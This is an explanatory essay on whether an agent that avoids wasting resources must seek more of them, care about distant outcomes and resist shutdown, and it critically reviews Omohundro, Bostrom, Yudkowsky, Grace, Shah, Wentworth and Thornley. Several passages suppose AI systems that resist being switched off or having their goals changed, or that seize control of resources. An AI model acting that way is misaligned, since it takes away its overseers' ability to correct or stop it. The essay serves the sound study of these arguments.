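# Resource coherence and what it implies about power-seeking, goal scope and time horizon

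## What it means for an agent not to waste resources, and what is inferred from it

In decision theory and artificial intelligence (AI) research, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a person, a company or a chess program. Agents need resources, which are things they can hold, spend or trade to help them get other things, such as money, energy, computing time and free time. An agent is resource-coherent if it wastes nothing by its own standards, meaning that no other available use of its resources would have served one of its goals better without serving another worse.

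Since about 2007, some writers on the dangers of AI have argued that a system with something like the modest property of not wasting resources will probably seek more money, energy and computing power than its makers gave it, and will resist being switched off. These predictions may well be right about some systems, but whether they follow from the absence of waste is a separate question.

### Waste, money pumps and expected utility

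*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an introductory essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who cares only about how many lives he saves. A $100,000 dialysis machine will save three lives, a $1,000,000 liver transplant will save one child, and $10,000 of hygiene training for nurses will save an expected hundred lives. If the administrator pays for the transplant and leaves the nurses untrained, he wastes money, because he could save more people by spending the same budget differently.

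If he has made every such improvement, an outsider can describe his choices as though he had put a consistent price on a life, such as $500,000, and had bought everything that cost less per life and refused everything that cost more. (The rule is only approximate when options are large and indivisible, since he may be unable to afford a good one.) He need not have any such number in mind. At that price, more money would let him save about one more life for every $500,000. Economists call this a shadow price, meaning how much better an agent could do, by its own standards, with one more unit of a resource.

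A strategy is dominated if another available strategy does better in some respect the agent cares about and equally well in all others. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange. If she had made no trades, she would have had three more apples and the same number of oranges. Her trading was therefore a mistake if she likes apples at all, however much she values them relative to oranges.

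A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that leaves it worse off than if it had refused them all. Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He starts with a mushroom slice and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple. He then swaps the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom, both for free. He now has the slice he began with and one penny less.

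Expected utility extends this kind of bookkeeping to uncertain outcomes by adding up the values of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose Alice values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5, and someone offers to take one of her apples and flip a coin, giving her an orange on heads and three plums on tails. The gamble is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75 to her, against 1 for the apple, so she should accept. An agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility is an expected utility maximiser, and its assignment of values to outcomes is its utility function. Many writers hold that an agent that avoids every dominated strategy must behave this way. Others dispute this inference, and the theorems usually cited for it rely on further assumptions.

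### Using a hundred units well, and trying to get two hundred

Making the most of one's resources can mean using them efficiently or expanding them. For a charity kitchen with 100 kilograms of rice, efficient use means cooking the rice without burning any and sending the meals where people are hungriest. Expansion means acting to increase the resources or influence an agent holds, as when the kitchen asks suppliers for another 100 kilograms. A kitchen can be good at either and bad at the other. For example, it might fill a warehouse with rice but let half of it rot.

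Let R be the amount of a resource an agent holds, and let V(R) be the best result, by its own standards, that it can get from that amount. Resource coherence requires the agent to achieve V(R), whereas expansion is an attempt to increase R. If the agent can leave a surplus unused without loss, V never falls as R grows, but it may not rise either. For example, suppose 100 kilograms of rice feeds everyone a kitchen exists to feed. Beyond that point, V is flat, the shadow price of rice is zero, and even a kitchen that wastes nothing has no reason to get more.

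A defender of the alarming predictions can fairly point out that avoiding waste sometimes requires acquiring more resources, since an agent can invest the resources it has. Suppose the kitchen is still turning people away, and one kilogram of rice used for a fundraising dinner would reliably bring in ten. A kitchen that declines to hold the dinner is then wasting rice, as strictly defined. Resource coherence therefore requires an agent to expand when more resources would serve its goal, more are available, getting them uses up less than it brings in, and nothing else the agent cares about stands in the way. These four conditions depend on the agent's goals and circumstances, and an agent can avoid waste whether or not they hold.

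### Omohundro's drives

In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro separated efficiency from acquisition and started with waste. Everything a system does uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). He used "vulnerability" for anything that uses these up without benefit from the system's own point of view. Circular preferences like the pizza eater's are one kind, and accepting a set of bets that loses money whatever the outcome is another.

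Omohundro then asked why any real machine should be free of vulnerabilities. He recalled a male bird that mistook its reflection in the shiny bumper of his family's car for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Evolution had not removed this fault because it corrects only errors that harmed an animal's ancestors in their own circumstances. A system able to inspect and rewrite itself, by contrast, could look for faults that nobody had yet exploited, and would have an incentive to remove them. In the limit, he argued, it would behave as a maximiser of expected utility.

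Omohundro introduced what he called drives only after this. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, lists four: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In the talk he described the efficiency drive as doing the same tasks better with the same resources, and the acquisition drive as obtaining more resources to raise expected utility. The abstract of his next paper, which he posted in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), also names the acquisition of resources and "their efficient utilization" separately.

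*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) argues for efficiency on the grounds that an improvement uses resources once but benefits the system for the rest of its life. It also gives a rule for dividing up what a system already has, the "resource balance principle". For example, a designer dividing a body's space between heart and lungs should enlarge whichever organ adds more at the margin, until an extra bit of space would add equally to either. The same rule applies to memory, computer code and staff. It determines how to divide a given total but has no bearing on whether to seek a larger one.

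Omohundro needed a further premise to argue that agents will acquire resources. In the 2007 talk, he said the drives apply to any agent "if its goals are improved by having more resources", and he believed that almost any goal meets this condition. His usual example is a robot whose utility function rewards only winning games of chess. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so he concluded that the robot has reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would rather have resources early, because it can use them for longer and keep others from getting them first. It also has reason to go to space, where most resources are.

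The chess robot's behaviour in this story depends heavily on its goal. "Win as many games as possible" has no ceiling, so V keeps rising. A robot built to win one game this afternoon, and already sure of winning it, would satisfy the same requirements of efficiency but have little use for a bank. Omohundro knew that goals could be written differently. In the 2007 talk he said that designers might build in limits on resource use, though he thought the pressure to get round them would remain, and he noted that the pull towards space is strongest "if their time horizon is very long". *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008) defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

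The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who took up the argument a few years later in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge like those people feel, whereas the argument is about means that happen to be useful. Most people have good reason to fill in a tax return, for example, without having a drive to do it. Bostrom's own term, "instrumental convergence", refers to the claim that some means, such as resources and survival, are useful for most final goals and so likely to be pursued.

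### Three inferences

Put at full strength, the inferences from resource coherence are these. A resource-coherent agent must:

1. value acquiring more resources than it has;
2. care about outcomes that are wide in scope or distant in time;
3. resist being shut down and having its goals changed.

Few people have defended them with the "must" intact. It is worth seeing what the main authors did say.

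Omohundro put the claim about acquisition most boldly, telling an audience in 2007, "They want more matter, they want more free energy, they want more space." Bostrom made a more qualified claim, that "an extremely wide range of possible final goals" would give a superintelligence without rivals reason to acquire resources without limit, because once it could build self-reproducing space probes, further expansion would use almost none of its existing resources. He thought this applied even to an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips, since it could keep using resources to check that there really were 32, as long as it had nothing better to do and gave up nothing that mattered by checking. But he allowed that agents that can't acquire resources easily may not find it worthwhile, and that competitors of similar power complicate the picture in ways he did not claim to understand fully.

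Omohundro and Bostrom both assume the conclusion of the second inference instead of deriving it. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) reasoned that a system that improves its algorithms will have "better performance forever", and that such a change is therefore very good for it. That follows only if the system cares about the indefinite future. Bostrom was more careful and opened his case for self-preservation by supposing a final goal "that extends some way into the future". He also maintained that an agent that cared only about one small region of space could still take resources from the rest of the cosmos to build computers and defences for that region. If he is right, an agent with narrow concerns can still have wide effects, and someone worried about those effects does not need the second inference.

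The closest thing to an argument for this inference is that an agent achieves more when it stops wasting resources. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021; primary author Katja Grace) compares an incoherent agent to a company that goes through three chief executives with different views, one pushing into textiles and the next cutting everything outside the core business. It suggests that without the waste, the company would get further in whatever direction it took. This seems plausible, but it means only that the agent would get better at pursuing the goals it already had, which could be large or small, near-term or long-term.

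Omohundro was again emphatic about shutdown, claiming in 2007 that "virtually any rational economic agent is going to work very hard for self-preservation". An unplugged chess robot wins no more games, so every future in which it is unplugged scores very low. It would also resist being taught checkers, because that would mean less chess. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro listed exceptions: a system whose utility function refers to itself in a peculiar way, one that would need too many resources to store its whole utility function, and one that adds a taste for revenge to deter attackers. Bostrom thought that for software, which can copy itself, keeping its goals intact might matter more than keeping any particular copy running. These arguments assume that the agent's goal gives weight to what happens after shutdown, and that the agent itself would be useful in bringing it about.

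People reject these inferences on different grounds. Yudkowsky takes the dangers of AI seriously, but he wrote that the coherence theorem in his essay "says nothing about which things to value more than others". Grace, reporting an argument by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, went further: "Coherence arguments do not exclude any behavior." Whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks exactly that history above all others, so a machine that lies twitching on the floor may be perfectly coherent. Grace still expected real systems to become more goal-directed as they become more coherent, and she counted accruing resources as part of being goal-directed. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a Utrecht University blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems, argues that fears about such drives are misguided. The post takes Omohundro to be describing AI systems "of the kind we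 already have", but his 2008 talk concerned "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system", so an objection that holds for present machines would not settle the matter.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

The disagreement is partly one about quantifiers. "Must", "most" and "in fact" are different claims, and different evidence bears on each.

A proof shows what must be true of every agent that meets its assumptions. When the assumptions are weak, the result applies to many agents, which is why the theorems about avoiding waste have such prestige in this debate. But a proof that starts from the absence of waste and ends with consistent preferences does not show anything about concrete things such as rice, banks or spaceships. To show anything about them, a proof also needs a premise about the agent's goals.

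A single example of an agent that wastes nothing and doesn't seek more resources would refute the claim that such agents must seek them. The charity kitchen whose people are all fed is a rough counterexample. A proper one needs a full specification of the agent's goal and options, and a check that it avoids every dominated strategy, since an agent that doesn't expand might be wasteful in some less obvious way. Even a valid counterexample would not refute Omohundro's claim about "almost any goal", which allows for exceptions.

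A claim about "most" goals requires measuring the share of an agent's possible goals for which the best course of action involves gaining or keeping power. That share depends on how one weights the goals. The share among all goals that can be written down mathematically may differ a good deal from the share among goals that engineers would choose or that training would instil.

Consumers, firms and AI systems all provide some evidence of what agents actually do, but it is difficult to find cases in which coherence varies and the goal does not. Omohundro offered American corporations as analogues of the machines he had in mind, since the law gives them a mandate to maximise profit. They do seek more money, but money is their goal, and badly run corporations have that goal as much as well-run ones do.

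## What the non-waste theorems prove

The hospital administrator and Alice the fruit trader both illustrate that if an agent could not rearrange its choices to get more of what it wants, an observer can describe those choices with one consistent set of prices. Whether the agent would also want a bigger budget or more fruit depends on what Yudkowsky assumed about it.

### Prices for lives and fruit

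In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky gives the administrator, Robert, a budget of $100,000,000 and stipulates that he does not care about money. If Robert paid for one option at $700,000 per life and refused another at $400,000 per life, he could save more people by moving money from the first to the second. Once he has made every such move, his choices fit a consistent price per life, though more than one price may fit. For example, if he buys everything that costs under $500,000 per life and refuses everything that costs over $600,000, both $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices.

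A dollar is worth something in lives here only because Robert could have spent it on something else. Dollars are interchangeable, so each is worth the same. But suppose Robert has $4,000,000 left and the best remaining option would save 15 lives for $5,000,000. He may have to settle for saving 8 lives with his $4,000,000. Another $1,000,000 would then save seven more people, while another $1,000 might save nobody.

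Alice has no single thing to count, so Yudkowsky looks at her exchange rates. Giving eight apples for two oranges makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples to her, but she then traded an orange for two apples, which makes sense only if it is worth at most two. No exchange rate fits both trades, and this inconsistency left her three apples short.

If Alice valued an orange at 2 apples, a plum at 0.5 and a strawberry at 0.1, she would give four strawberries for a plum, since 0.4 is less than 0.5. She would refuse to give forty strawberries for an orange and an apple, since 4 is more than 3. An agent that always trades by fixed values like these cannot end up where Alice did.

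The same reasoning covers Robert if he values one child's life as much as five old people's lives. Moving $100,000 from saving eight old people to saving two children is then a gain by his standards. But if he elsewhere twice passes up saving one child to save two old people, he ends with the same number of children saved and four fewer old people. He would have avoided this loss by applying any fixed exchange rate to all his choices.

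Yudkowsky assumed that Robert's budget is given, so the theorem concerns only how he divides it. He also assumed that Alice prefers more of each fruit to less, if she has the same amount of the others. Her willingness to accept a free apple follows directly from this second assumption, so citing the theorem as proof of it would be circular.

### The shadow price

A short derivation gives the general form. Suppose an agent has R units of a resource and puts x units into one use and y into another. Let U(x, y) measure how well the result serves the agent's goal. The agent can't use more than it has, so x + y ≤ R.

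Suppose it has spent everything and put something into both uses. Write Uₓ for the gain per extra unit of x, and U_y for the gain per extra unit of y. If Uₓ were larger, the agent could do better by moving a little from y to x, and if U_y were larger it could do better by moving a little the other way. An agent that wastes nothing must therefore have

Uₓ = U_y = λ.

If the two uses have different prices, the same condition applies to the gain per dollar. Robert's list is a discrete version of this, with many uses and a gain of about one life per $500,000.

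The number λ is the shadow price, which measures the value of a larger budget. If the agent gets a small extra amount dR, each bit adds to the result at the rate λ, whether it goes to x or y, because the agent has already balanced the two uses. The agent's best result from R units, V(R), therefore rises by λ × dR, so λ is the slope of V(R).

An agent may also leave some of its resource unspent. The general conditions are that λ is at least 0, that the unspent amount R − x − y is at least 0, and that

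λ × (R − x − y) = 0.

If the agent sensibly leaves something over, another unit would be of no use to it and λ is 0. If λ is positive, the agent leaves nothing over. (These conditions are enough to identify the best division when the resource is finely divisible and each use has constant or diminishing returns.)

Suppose a farmer has 100 litres of water for his beans and tomatoes. If he gives x litres to the beans and y to the tomatoes, his harvest is worth 10√x + 20√y to him. Another litre is worth 5/√x on the beans and 10/√y on the tomatoes. These are equal when y = 4x, so he should give 20 litres to the beans and 80 to the tomatoes. His harvest is then worth about 223.6, and his shadow price is 5/√20, or about 1.12 per litre.

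A careless farmer with the same crops might give each of them 50 litres. His harvest is worth about 212.1, which the careful farmer could have got from 90 litres, so he wastes the equivalent of ten. He too would like more water, since another litre split evenly would add about 1.06. If he learned to divide his water properly, another litre would add slightly more. But if he only needed a harvest worth 223.6, he would need about 111 litres while he was careless and only 100 afterwards. Eliminating waste can therefore raise or lower an agent's demand for resources, depending on its goal.

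Suppose an orchid grower also has 100 litres, and her plants need exactly 20 litres in one bed and 30 in the other. Any more or less harms them. She can measure the water exactly and has no other plans, so she has no reason to keep a reserve. She uses 50 litres and leaves 50 in the tank. This is not waste, because no other use of the spare water would serve anything she wants. Her best attainable result is the same for every budget from 50 litres up, so her shadow price is 0. With 40 litres, she would want only ten more. Her position is the same as the charity kitchen's once it has fed everyone, although bounded goals like hers raise complications when an agent is uncertain whether it has succeeded.

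### Acting on a positive shadow price

The farmer would welcome rain, but whether he goes to get more water himself depends on how much he must use to get it. Suppose he can spend 10 litres priming a pump that brings up 15. He ends with 105 litres and a harvest worth about 229.1 instead of 223.6, so he should prime the pump. If the pump brought up only 8 litres, he would end with 98 litres and a harvest worth about 221.4, so he should not.

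If he gives up something other than water to get more, the shadow price is the most he should give up per litre for a small amount. It falls as his tank fills. Suppose each litre takes labour that he counts as a loss of 1 on the same scale as his harvest. He should get 25 more litres and stop at 125, where the gain from another litre would equal the loss. More water would always improve his harvest, but beyond 125 litres the improvement would be smaller than the loss from the labour.

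If his harvest values also measure his attitude to gambles, he should refuse to stake all his water on a fair coin for double or nothing. Winning would give him 200 litres and a harvest worth 316.2, so the bet's expected value is 158.1, well below the 223.6 he gets by keeping his water. He should accept only if his chance of winning is above about 71 per cent. An agent can therefore have a strong use for more resources and still turn down a risky way of getting them.

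### Resources as a premise

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who thinks highly of coherence theorems, has pointed out that they need something that works like money. Having more of it must be better, other things being equal, and amounts of it must add up. An observer can then infer that an agent prefers one situation to another from its willingness to spend to get there. If someone pays a dollar for each of three swaps that bring him back to the pizza he started with, the lost $3 is evidence of a fault only if he would rather have kept it.

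Wentworth adds that the agent need not want money for its own sake. Robert doesn't, for example, and it is enough that he can exchange money for something he does want. But the theorems still assume that the agent has a use for resources, so they can't be the reason to expect it to have one.

Money pumps also require only that an agent has a reason to avoid losses, which is compatible with having no reason to seek gains. Suppose the orchid grower has exactly 50 litres. Losing one would hurt her plants, so she has a reason not to give up a litre in a cycle of trades that otherwise leaves her where she started, but a fifty-first litre would do nothing for her. If she has 100 litres, she can go through that cycle fifty times before she loses anything she cares about.

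Wentworth does expect agents with large effects on the world to want things like energy and money. His reason is instrumental convergence, which he describes as a separate argument with several difficult steps. One step is to say what makes something a resource. Wentworth asks what program a researcher could run to find the resources in a simulated world with unfamiliar physics. Nobody has a general answer, and a proof that agents seek resources would need one or would have to specify the resources by hand.

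*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a later post by Wentworth and David Lorell, involves no money or traders. It describes an agent that moves between states over a series of steps, with no uncertainty, and cares only about the state it ends in. Suppose the states are rooms, the agent can go from any room to any other at each step, and it always stays where it is. If this policy is optimal, the kitchen must be at least as good a place to end up as the hall, because the agent stays in the kitchen when it could go to the hall. By the same reasoning, the hall must be at least as good as the kitchen. This holds for every pair of rooms, so the policy can be optimal only if all the rooms are equally good places to end up.

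Wentworth and Lorell prove that this happens exactly when an agent's choices contradict one another in a chain that links all the final states. They also argue that the result still holds if the agent makes small mistakes, since contradictory choices by a nearly optimal agent would mean that it values the outcomes almost equally. Their proof does not work if the agent is unsure which state it is in.

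Wentworth and Lorell deliberately gave the agent no rewards along the way. If a modeller can assign any rewards to earlier steps, every policy is optimal for some set of rewards, because the modeller can reward whatever the agent does enough to outweigh any later reward. The theorem therefore constrains agents that are mainly trying to affect something later on, but barely constrains agents with short-range aims. It does not show that coherent agents must care about the distant future, because Wentworth and Lorell assume a concern with later outcomes rather than derive it. The theorem also does not imply that coherent agents tend to expand, since an agent that always heads for the smallest room is as coherent, in their sense, as one that always heads for the largest.

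### Fitting a goal to any behaviour

Shah's argument that coherence excludes no behaviour starts with any robot and a list of what it would do after every possible history of the world. We can define a utility function that awards 1 point at each step for doing what is on the list and 0 for doing anything else. The robot gets a perfect score, and any other course of action gets less. This works for the twitching machine and for a robot that always picks the option labelled "A".

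The construction needs an extra condition if a run can end early. A robot that earned a point for each correct twitch might do better by departing from its routine once, to prevent someone from switching it off, and then twitching for longer. To rule this out, the utility function must award nothing after the robot first departs from its routine. A robot that wants as many twitches as possible thus has a reason to survive and perhaps a use for spare batteries, but one that wants an exact history has neither.

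Shah concluded that arguments for danger need a further premise, that the AI system cares about outcomes in the ordinary sense. He objected to people presenting the danger as though it followed from mathematics, but he did not deny that the premise might be true. He observed that in a world without chance, the usual axioms of expected utility require little more than that an agent which chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C, and that it would be strange if a catastrophe followed from that.

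Grace (2021) made two replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. First, coherence can make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible. Second, whether an agent is coherent depends on what it actually wants, which an observer may not be able to infer from its behaviour. She imagines an assistant program that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than he could have had for $5. One can invent a goal that this sequence serves perfectly, but if the program actually wants its user to have money and a good membership, it has a reason to change.

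Grace sees three ways such a reason could have effects: the agent might reform itself, its designers might correct it, or more coherent agents might outcompete it. According to AI Impacts, an agent would reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, the likely losses are large enough to be worth attention, it responds to them by wanting to become coherent, and it can alter its own preferences. Grace does not claim to know how strong the pressure is. She notes that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and that in the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of decisions about gambles, people still make choices that no utility function fits.

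Grace and Shah disagreed less than their titles suggest. In the discussion of her post, Grace distinguished having goals weakly, meaning being drawn towards something at least sometimes, from pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that coherence gives an agent a reason to move from the first to the second, though he too was unsure how strong that push is. He thought the weaker step in the argument was from being intelligent to having goals at all. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that nobody knows what it means for a real system to be an expected utility maximiser. He compared utility to health points in video games, which support neat theorems but would be a poor guide to designing an artificial liver.

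Grace's reply is persuasive about waste but gives less support to the prediction that agents will expand. She includes accruing resources in what she means by "goal-directed", but her reasons concern agents that stop working against themselves. In one of her examples, a creature with inconsistent views on how many blue balls a red ball is worth settles on twelve. It will then get more of what it wants from the balls it trades, but it wanted balls before it became consistent. Like the careless farmer, it may come to value an additional unit more or less than before.

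Some defenders of the coherence argument now say that training supplies Shah's missing premise. If an environment scores systems on later outcomes, a system that goes round in circles will score badly, and so will one attached to an exact sequence of twitches. This is a good reason to expect trained systems to care about outcomes, but it depends on what the training rewards. Anyone arguing from there to expansion must still show that the rewarded outcomes call for more resources than the system has. Alex Turner, another AI researcher, has tried to supply this step by counting how many goals favour keeping options open, but that requires a way of weighting goals, which none of these theorems provides.

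### Do the theorems mention waste at all?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a more basic objection. He reviewed the theorems cited for the claim that only an expected utility maximiser is sure to avoid dominated strategies, and concluded that none of them proves it. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that expected utility can represent an agent's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy four conditions. It does not involve dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

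Completeness is the condition Thornley thinks people overlook. It requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

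She could lose a dollar to a money pump. She might swap the egg plus a dollar for the album, since she doesn't prefer what she has, and then swap the album for the egg alone. Thornley replies that she can avoid this by following a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She may still swap for the album, but will then keep it. He shows that if she knows which trades are coming, can reason ahead, and has transitive preferences, the rule protects her without ever requiring her to act against a preference.

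Shah accepted the point about completeness but thought it misleading to say that there were no coherence theorems, since any English summary of a theorem leaves out some premises. He gave a small theorem of his own. If an agent puts a price on every possible swap and nobody can money-pump it, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley replied that the theorem rules out cycles but does not show that the agent maximizes expected utility. Shah had also assumed completeness by giving the agent a price for every swap.

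Wentworth once used an example much like Thornley's, of a pizza eater who won't trade anchovy for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. He withdrew it in *Why Not Subagents?*, which argues that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies, and that agents with them will tend to make commitments that complete their preferences. Thornley replied in a comment on the post that this holds for agents that follow one particular rule, refusing any trade that looks worse on even one of their rankings. If the woman holds the egg and can get the egg plus a dollar only by first trading for the album, this rule makes her refuse the album and miss the extra dollar. Other rules avoid the loss, so Thornley seems to be right that avoiding dominated strategies does not by itself require a single utility function.

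His objection weakens the prediction of expansion less than it might seem to, because having a single utility function never implied expansion. The farmer and the orchid grower both have one. Incomplete preferences don't remove the wish for more either, since someone torn between the egg and the album may still want money that would help her get both. But they do let an agent do more things without waste. Suppose the farmer could take water from his neighbour's well, and has a preferential gap between a larger harvest and leaving the well alone. Another litre would be worth 1.12 to his harvest, and he would give up almost nothing to take it. He can still leave it there, and no coherence theorem implies that he is wasting anything.

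## Constructed agents with satiable or narrow goals

The orchid grower who uses 50 litres of water and leaves 50 in her tank wastes nothing and wants no more. But her tank doesn't leak, she measures perfectly, and nobody else wants her water. When such conditions don't hold, an agent with an equally modest goal may have reasons to acquire more resources. To find out whether it does, we can construct a few such agents, state their goals and options in full, and then add the complications.

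The same test for waste works for all of these agents. If a utility function covers everything an agent wants, the option with the highest expected utility can't be wasteful, because any option that served one want better and the rest equally well would have a higher expected utility. The remaining question is whether the best option involves getting more resources.

### A fixed target

Suppose a program controls a print shop's printer and 100 sheets of paper. Its utility is 1 if at least 50 posters exist by six o'clock and 0 otherwise. Each poster takes one sheet, the printer never fails, and the program can order more paper for free. Printing 50 posters by six gives it the maximum utility, so it wastes nothing by leaving the other 50 sheets in the tray.

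But printing 100 posters also gives 1, and so does ordering 10,000 sheets and filling the shop with posters. The program is indifferent between these options, so its choice depends on how its software breaks ties. Suppose it also has a mild preference for saving paper, and loses 0.001 for every sheet anyone uses on its behalf. Printing 50 posters then gives 0.95, printing 51 gives 0.949, and printing 49 gives −0.049. The program now strictly prefers to print 50, without any rule that forbids it to order more paper. This refutes the claim that a coherent agent must value acquiring more than it has.

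Penalising the print program's effort would work less well than penalising its use of paper. *Can we just make it lazy?*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), explains that a very lazy person who saw an easy way to create a much harder-working servant might well do so, and the servant need not be lazy. If the print program counted only its own effort, it could hand the job to a tireless helper, and the helper's use of 5,000 sheets would not lower the program's score. Because the program counts sheets, it would lose 5 points, far more than it would gain from the posters. The designer therefore has to penalise effects rather than effort, and must know which effects to penalise, which is easy in a print shop but hard almost anywhere else.

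Another way to limit an agent is to make it a satisficer, which stops once its prospects are good enough. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes one whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes and which is content once it expects to make at least 9. Being 90 per cent sure that it has made ten is enough, so it doesn't go back to count them. The title refers to the worry that a satisficer able to rewrite itself could reach its target by turning into a maximiser. This is possible, but a satisficer that already expects to meet its target has no more reason to make this change than not to.

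Whether Armstrong's satisficer is wasteful depends on what it wants. If it values each extra paperclip, it wastes an opportunity whenever it turns down a free one. If it doesn't, a target for the expected number of paperclips is an odd way to describe its goal. Suppose it will get nothing if a fair coin lands heads, and can choose between 9 and 20 paperclips if the coin lands tails. Before the toss, it must plan to take 20, because planning to take 9 gives an expected 4.5, which is below its target. After tails, a certain 9 meets the target, so it may abandon its plan and take 9. The print program avoids this problem because its target is for the actual outcome, not the expected one.

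*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a research project that starts from a similar idea. The agent tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal a given number, and overshooting counts as a miss. This removes the incentive to pursue ever larger amounts, but it does not by itself rule out extreme behaviour. An agent aiming for an expected value of 9 paperclips could take a one-in-a-million chance of making nine million. The designer needs a further rule for choosing among the many ways to hit the number.

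### Buying certainty

Real printers jam, and a program that has counted 50 posters may have miscounted. Bostrom used this kind of uncertainty to argue that an agent that wants only 32 paperclips could keep checking them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he applied the same argument to an agent that wants at least a million. The agent can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it always has something to gain by making a few more. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI whose only goal is to paint a particular car red. It spends extra energy making sure that the car is red and building defences so that nobody can ever paint it blue.

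The reasoning is valid. If more resources always reduce the chance of failure, however slightly, then V(R) always rises and the shadow price never reaches zero, even though the goal itself is strictly limited. But the size of the shadow price also matters. Suppose an agent gets utility 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and with r units of resources its chance of failure is

0.1 × 2^(−r/10).

With no resources, the agent fails one time in ten, and every ten units halve that chance. At 100 units, the chance of failure is about 0.0001, and ten more units would cut it by about 0.00005. If the agent can get those units without giving anything up or taking any risk, refusing them would be wasteful, so in this case coherence does require expansion.

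Now suppose that taking the ten units carries some chance of ruin, meaning the agent loses everything and certainly fails. It should take them only if that chance is below about 1 in 20,000. At 200 units, the limit for the next ten is about 1 in 21 million. An agent with 100 units has at most a 0.0001 chance of failing, so even an unlimited supply would not justify a 1 in 5,000 risk of ruin.

A small competing concern also makes the agent stop buying. If it counts each unit it takes as a loss of 0.00001, perhaps because it dislikes depriving others, it should stop at about 94 units. Beyond that, the extra certainty from another unit is worth less than the loss. The agent wastes nothing by stopping there, even though it is still uncertain whether it will succeed.

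These figures support the optimist's case only if expansion is risky or the agent minds its effects, and a defender of the argument can dispute both conditions. An AI system much more capable than its opponents might take resources at a risk far below 1 in 20,000. Leaving people alone could also be risky, since, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, humans might build a rival superintelligence. Suppose the agent thinks this threat gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin if it does nothing, while seizing control carries a 1 in 2,000 chance. It should then seize control, even though it wants only 50 posters. So a bounded goal makes an agent cautious, but a cautious agent may still seize control if it thinks that is safer.

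Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would need some reason to leave us resources that it could use itself. They compare this with how humans have endangered chimpanzees, mostly without malice, by taking land and wood that people wanted. Sparing the chimpanzees would have meant giving up a little of both, and too few people had a reason to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that a satiable goal can still be enormous, so an AI that would be content with one galaxy might start by using up the Earth.

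### One wish that never runs out

Most agents want more than one thing. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but won't stockpile oxygen canisters once she has enough air. The same person might keep improving the world for as long as she saw easy ways to do it. Someone with both desires is not satiable overall, because she can always use more resources for the second. They conclude that the more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one of them can never be fully satisfied.

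A wish that adds almost nothing to an agent's utility when it has few resources can determine its choices when the stakes are large. Suppose the agent in the failure model has an additional wish that adds 0.000001 to its utility for every unit it holds. At 100 units the wish contributes 0.0001, compared with nearly 1 from the main goal. Now suppose the agent is offered a gamble that yields 1,000,000 units if it succeeds and ruin if it fails. Without the wish, it would need a 99.99 per cent chance of success to accept. With the wish, success is worth about 2, so the agent should accept if the chance of success is better than even. If the prize were 100 million units, it should accept at a chance of about 1 in 100.

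An agent can be insatiable in the sense of always preferring more, though, without the value of having more ever growing very large. Suppose the extra wish adds 0.0001 × r/(r + 100) instead. This agent still prefers more resources at every level and will take whatever is free and safe. But the wish can never contribute more than 0.0001, so the agent still needs a chance of more than 99.9 per cent before it takes the gamble. The argument from one unsatisfied wish therefore proves only that the agent would like more resources. Proving that it would run serious risks for them also requires the value of the wish to grow large.

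A small wish can also discourage taking resources from others. If the agent with the growing wish also loses 0.00001 utility for every unit it takes from someone else, then taking is never worthwhile once the main goal is secure, however much there is to take. When an agent's large wants are nearly satisfied, its behaviour depends on the relative strength of its small ones, which coherence does not determine.

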